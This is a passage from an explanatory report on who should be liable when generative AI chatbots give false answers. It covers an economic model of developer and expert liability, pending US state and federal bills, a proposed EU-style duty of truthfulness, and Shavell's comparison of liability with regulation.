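Economists have begun to study how liability affects hallucinations. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) considers an expert, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient. The expert can ask an AI system, whose answer is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The expert can spend resources to check the answer, which exposes some hallucinations but not all. The developer can invest in making hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see whether it has.

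If the expert is liable for the harm, she checks the answer whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve its system, because it cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because the developer will pay for the harm. If she is strongly concerned about her reputation, she may instead check too much or avoid a risk that was worth taking.

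The developer's incentive can be calculated as follows. Let *q* be the chance that the risky treatment would be dangerous, *H* the harm, and *r* the chance that the system is reliable. If nobody checks the system's answers, harm occurs when the treatment is dangerous, the system hallucinates and the coin toss comes up "safe", so the expected harm is *q*(1 − *r*)*H*/2. In one illustration, De Chiara and colleagues set *q* at 30% and *H* at 20, so each extra percentage point of reliability saves a liable developer 0.03. If experts check every favourable answer and catch 80% of the hallucinations, each point saves only 0.006, so better checking by experts can make developers less careful.

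De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to check, checking is worthwhile, and the technology is neither very bad nor very good. With the values in their illustration, a liable expert would check a system that is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. She would not use a less reliable system, and she would trust a more reliable one without checking. Once the technology is good enough, developer liability is better because, of the two rules, only developer liability encourages further improvement.

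The result depends on the strong assumptions that every victim recovers the full loss, courts make no mistakes, and there is only one developer. If only a tenth of victims recovered anything, the developer's incentive would be a tenth as strong, as in the example of the €4 million safeguard. The comparison also concerns who pays rather than what the claimant must prove, so it does not directly test a presumption. Still, the argument about checking applies well to false statements. Neither the homeowner nor the patient could easily check the answer, which favours making the developer pay in both cases.

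In February 2025, New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S5668, which would do the opposite. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), would bar a company that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot from disclaiming liability when materially incorrect information causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. But the bill excludes developers that license their technology to others, so the warfarin patient could rely on it only against the pharmacy.

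In the economic model, the pharmacy would have a reason to check the chatbot's answers, but the developer would have little reason to improve a model whose accuracy the pharmacy cannot observe. The pharmacy could insist on a contract that requires the developer to reimburse it. Microsoft made a similar promise to paying customers in 2023 for copyright claims, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such promises can commit a developer to invest more. A small pharmacy may not have the bargaining power to get such a promise.

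The homeowner would do better under the New York bill than under the Illinois one, because the New York bill covers financial loss and the developer of the general-purpose chatbot also operates it. The company could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially remedying the harm within 30 days of notice, which in practice would mean repaying most of the €2,000. For bodily harm, the company could not avoid liability this way, and the bill protects third parties as well as users. Tervane would get nothing because it suffered neither bodily harm nor a loss as a user.

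The bill is also ambiguously drafted, because a rule that a company "may not disclaim liability" does not clearly make the company liable in the first place. A court might read the rule as creating liability, because the exception for prompt correction would otherwise have little purpose, or it might still require the claimant to prove negligence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act*, SB3368, uses similar wording and could cause the same dispute.

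### Immunity in return for disclosure

Immunity for compliant developers is most justified when a professional stands between the system and the person at risk. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes this approach. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield with a transparency requirement. According to PYMNTS, developers would have immunity only if they published the main design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and how it performs. The immunity would apply only when licensed professionals use the product.

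The patient asked the chatbot himself, so he could still sue the developer. If a pharmacist had asked it and passed on the answer, the developer would be immune and the pharmacist would be responsible. A pharmacist can check a drug database and the patient usually cannot, which makes this rule less one-sided than it sounds.

The economic model gives some support to this exchange. De Chiara and colleagues show that if everybody can observe how accurate a system is, making the expert liable leads to the right amount of both investment and checking. Experts would pay more for a better system, so the developer would have a commercial reason to improve it. But the published figures would have to cover the questions experts ask, because a pharmacist cannot learn from a general accuracy score on a model card how often the system is wrong about warfarin.

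Without that information, immunity seems hard to justify. In the model, if neither side is liable, the expert behaves as recklessly as when the developer pays the damages, and the developer invests as little as when the expert pays them. Immunity also removes any reason to do more than the law requires. Colorado's abandoned presumption in favour of compliant developers had a similar weakness, although the attorney general could rebut it.

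### A duty of truthfulness

All the rules discussed so far apply only when someone has a loss worth suing over. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned about errors that nobody would take to court. Their concept of careless speech draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", in which the speaker is indifferent to whether a statement is true. Careless speech differs from disinformation because it requires no intent to deceive, and from libel because it need not damage anyone's reputation. An answer that presents one school of thought as the settled view can be careless speech even if every sentence in it is defensible.

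They found that existing duties to tell the truth in EU law mostly bind particular professions, sectors and state institutions, and seldom private companies. They therefore propose a new duty for developers of specialised and general-purpose language models to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a wider and more representative range of sources, and decide what counts as truth through open, democratic processes.

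The case for such a duty is strongest where many people each suffer a small harm. A regulator can test the boiler-servicing chatbot even if none of the 200,000 households complains. If it has a one in four chance of discovering in a given year that the developer left out the €4 million safeguard, a fine of more than €16 million makes the safeguard worth buying, however few households sue.

A broad duty of truthfulness is hard to apply because someone must decide what is true. A regulator can easily establish whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, but it would have much more trouble with the causes of inflation. A government might also use the duty against answers it disliked. Wachter and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they criticise developers for reducing truth to whatever a reference dataset contains. Democratic procedures may help choose sources, but a majority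 can be wrong about a fact. In the United States, free-speech law would probably block such a broad duty anyway.

A narrower duty could work better. The regulator would name subjects with reliable reference sources, such as drug interactions and filing deadlines, and set a maximum rate of false answers for each. This would not cover most careless speech, as Wachter and colleagues use the term, because oversimplifications and one-sided accounts cannot be tested against a single correct answer. Rules on disclosing sources may address those problems better than penalties for false answers.

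### Using liability and regulation together

A duty that a regulator enforces does not compensate the warfarin patient, but it could make his lawsuit easier. If he showed that the chatbot exceeded a legal limit on dangerous answers about medicines, the court would presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. He could show this with the regulator's test results instead of paying an expert to repeat the tests.

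In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation. Liability is better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it is often cheaper because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation is better when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape being sued. AI developers know their systems better than any agency, and the largest can pay, which favors liability, but many victims of false statements never find out what happened, which favors regulation.

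Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both liability and regulation. In a related model from the same year, he showed that the regulatory standard should then be lower than under regulation alone. Liability gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to do more than the minimum, so the regulator does not have to impose the same expensive precaution on everyone. This is also an argument against treating compliance as a complete defence, because the companies with the greatest risks would then stop at the minimum.

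The liability rule for a false statement should depend on the harm it causes. Strict liability with a presumption of defect, as in the EU, suits bodily injury from answers about medicines. A rebuttable presumption of fault is a better compromise for reputational and financial loss, where strict liability would give developers too strong a reason to withhold true statements. A regulator has to act on small errors that affect many people. The drawback is that a company may have to meet three standards for one chatbot, so the regulator's tests should count as evidence in both injury cases and cases about reputational or financial loss.

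American politicians disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, though experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act on their own. The White House also recommended in March 2026 that states be prevented from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026). That limit would not affect the homeowner or the patient, who used a chatbot lawfully.

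U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft mainly concerns harm by AI agents, while the AI LEAD Act, discussed earlier, would apply product liability law to AI systems more generally.

The SAFE AI Act relies mainly on regulation. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models, as well as emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and that the government could block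 dangerous models. The announcement does not mention compensation for people harmed by false statements.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, as far as published records show.

| Proposal | Who would pay for a false answer | Would it help Tervane? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S5668 | the company that runs the chatbot | no, because it is not a user and suffered no bodily harm | introduced in February 2025 |
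| Illinois HB5044 | developer or deployer, even if careful | no, because it is a company | back in the House Rules Committee since 27 March 2026; hearing in May |
| Illinois SB3368 | as in New York | probably not | back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since 22 May 2026 |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | as in HB5044, which copies its liability rule | probably not | model text for legislators to adopt |
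| RISE Act | the professional who relied on the answer | no | introduced in June 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | no compensation announced, only civil penalties for developers | probably not | discussion draft |

The dates for the Illinois bills come from the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) and LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if the current General Assembly does not pass them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments in November. They intend the Act as a minimum that states may exceed, so a state could add its own presumption for false statements even if Congress passed the Act.
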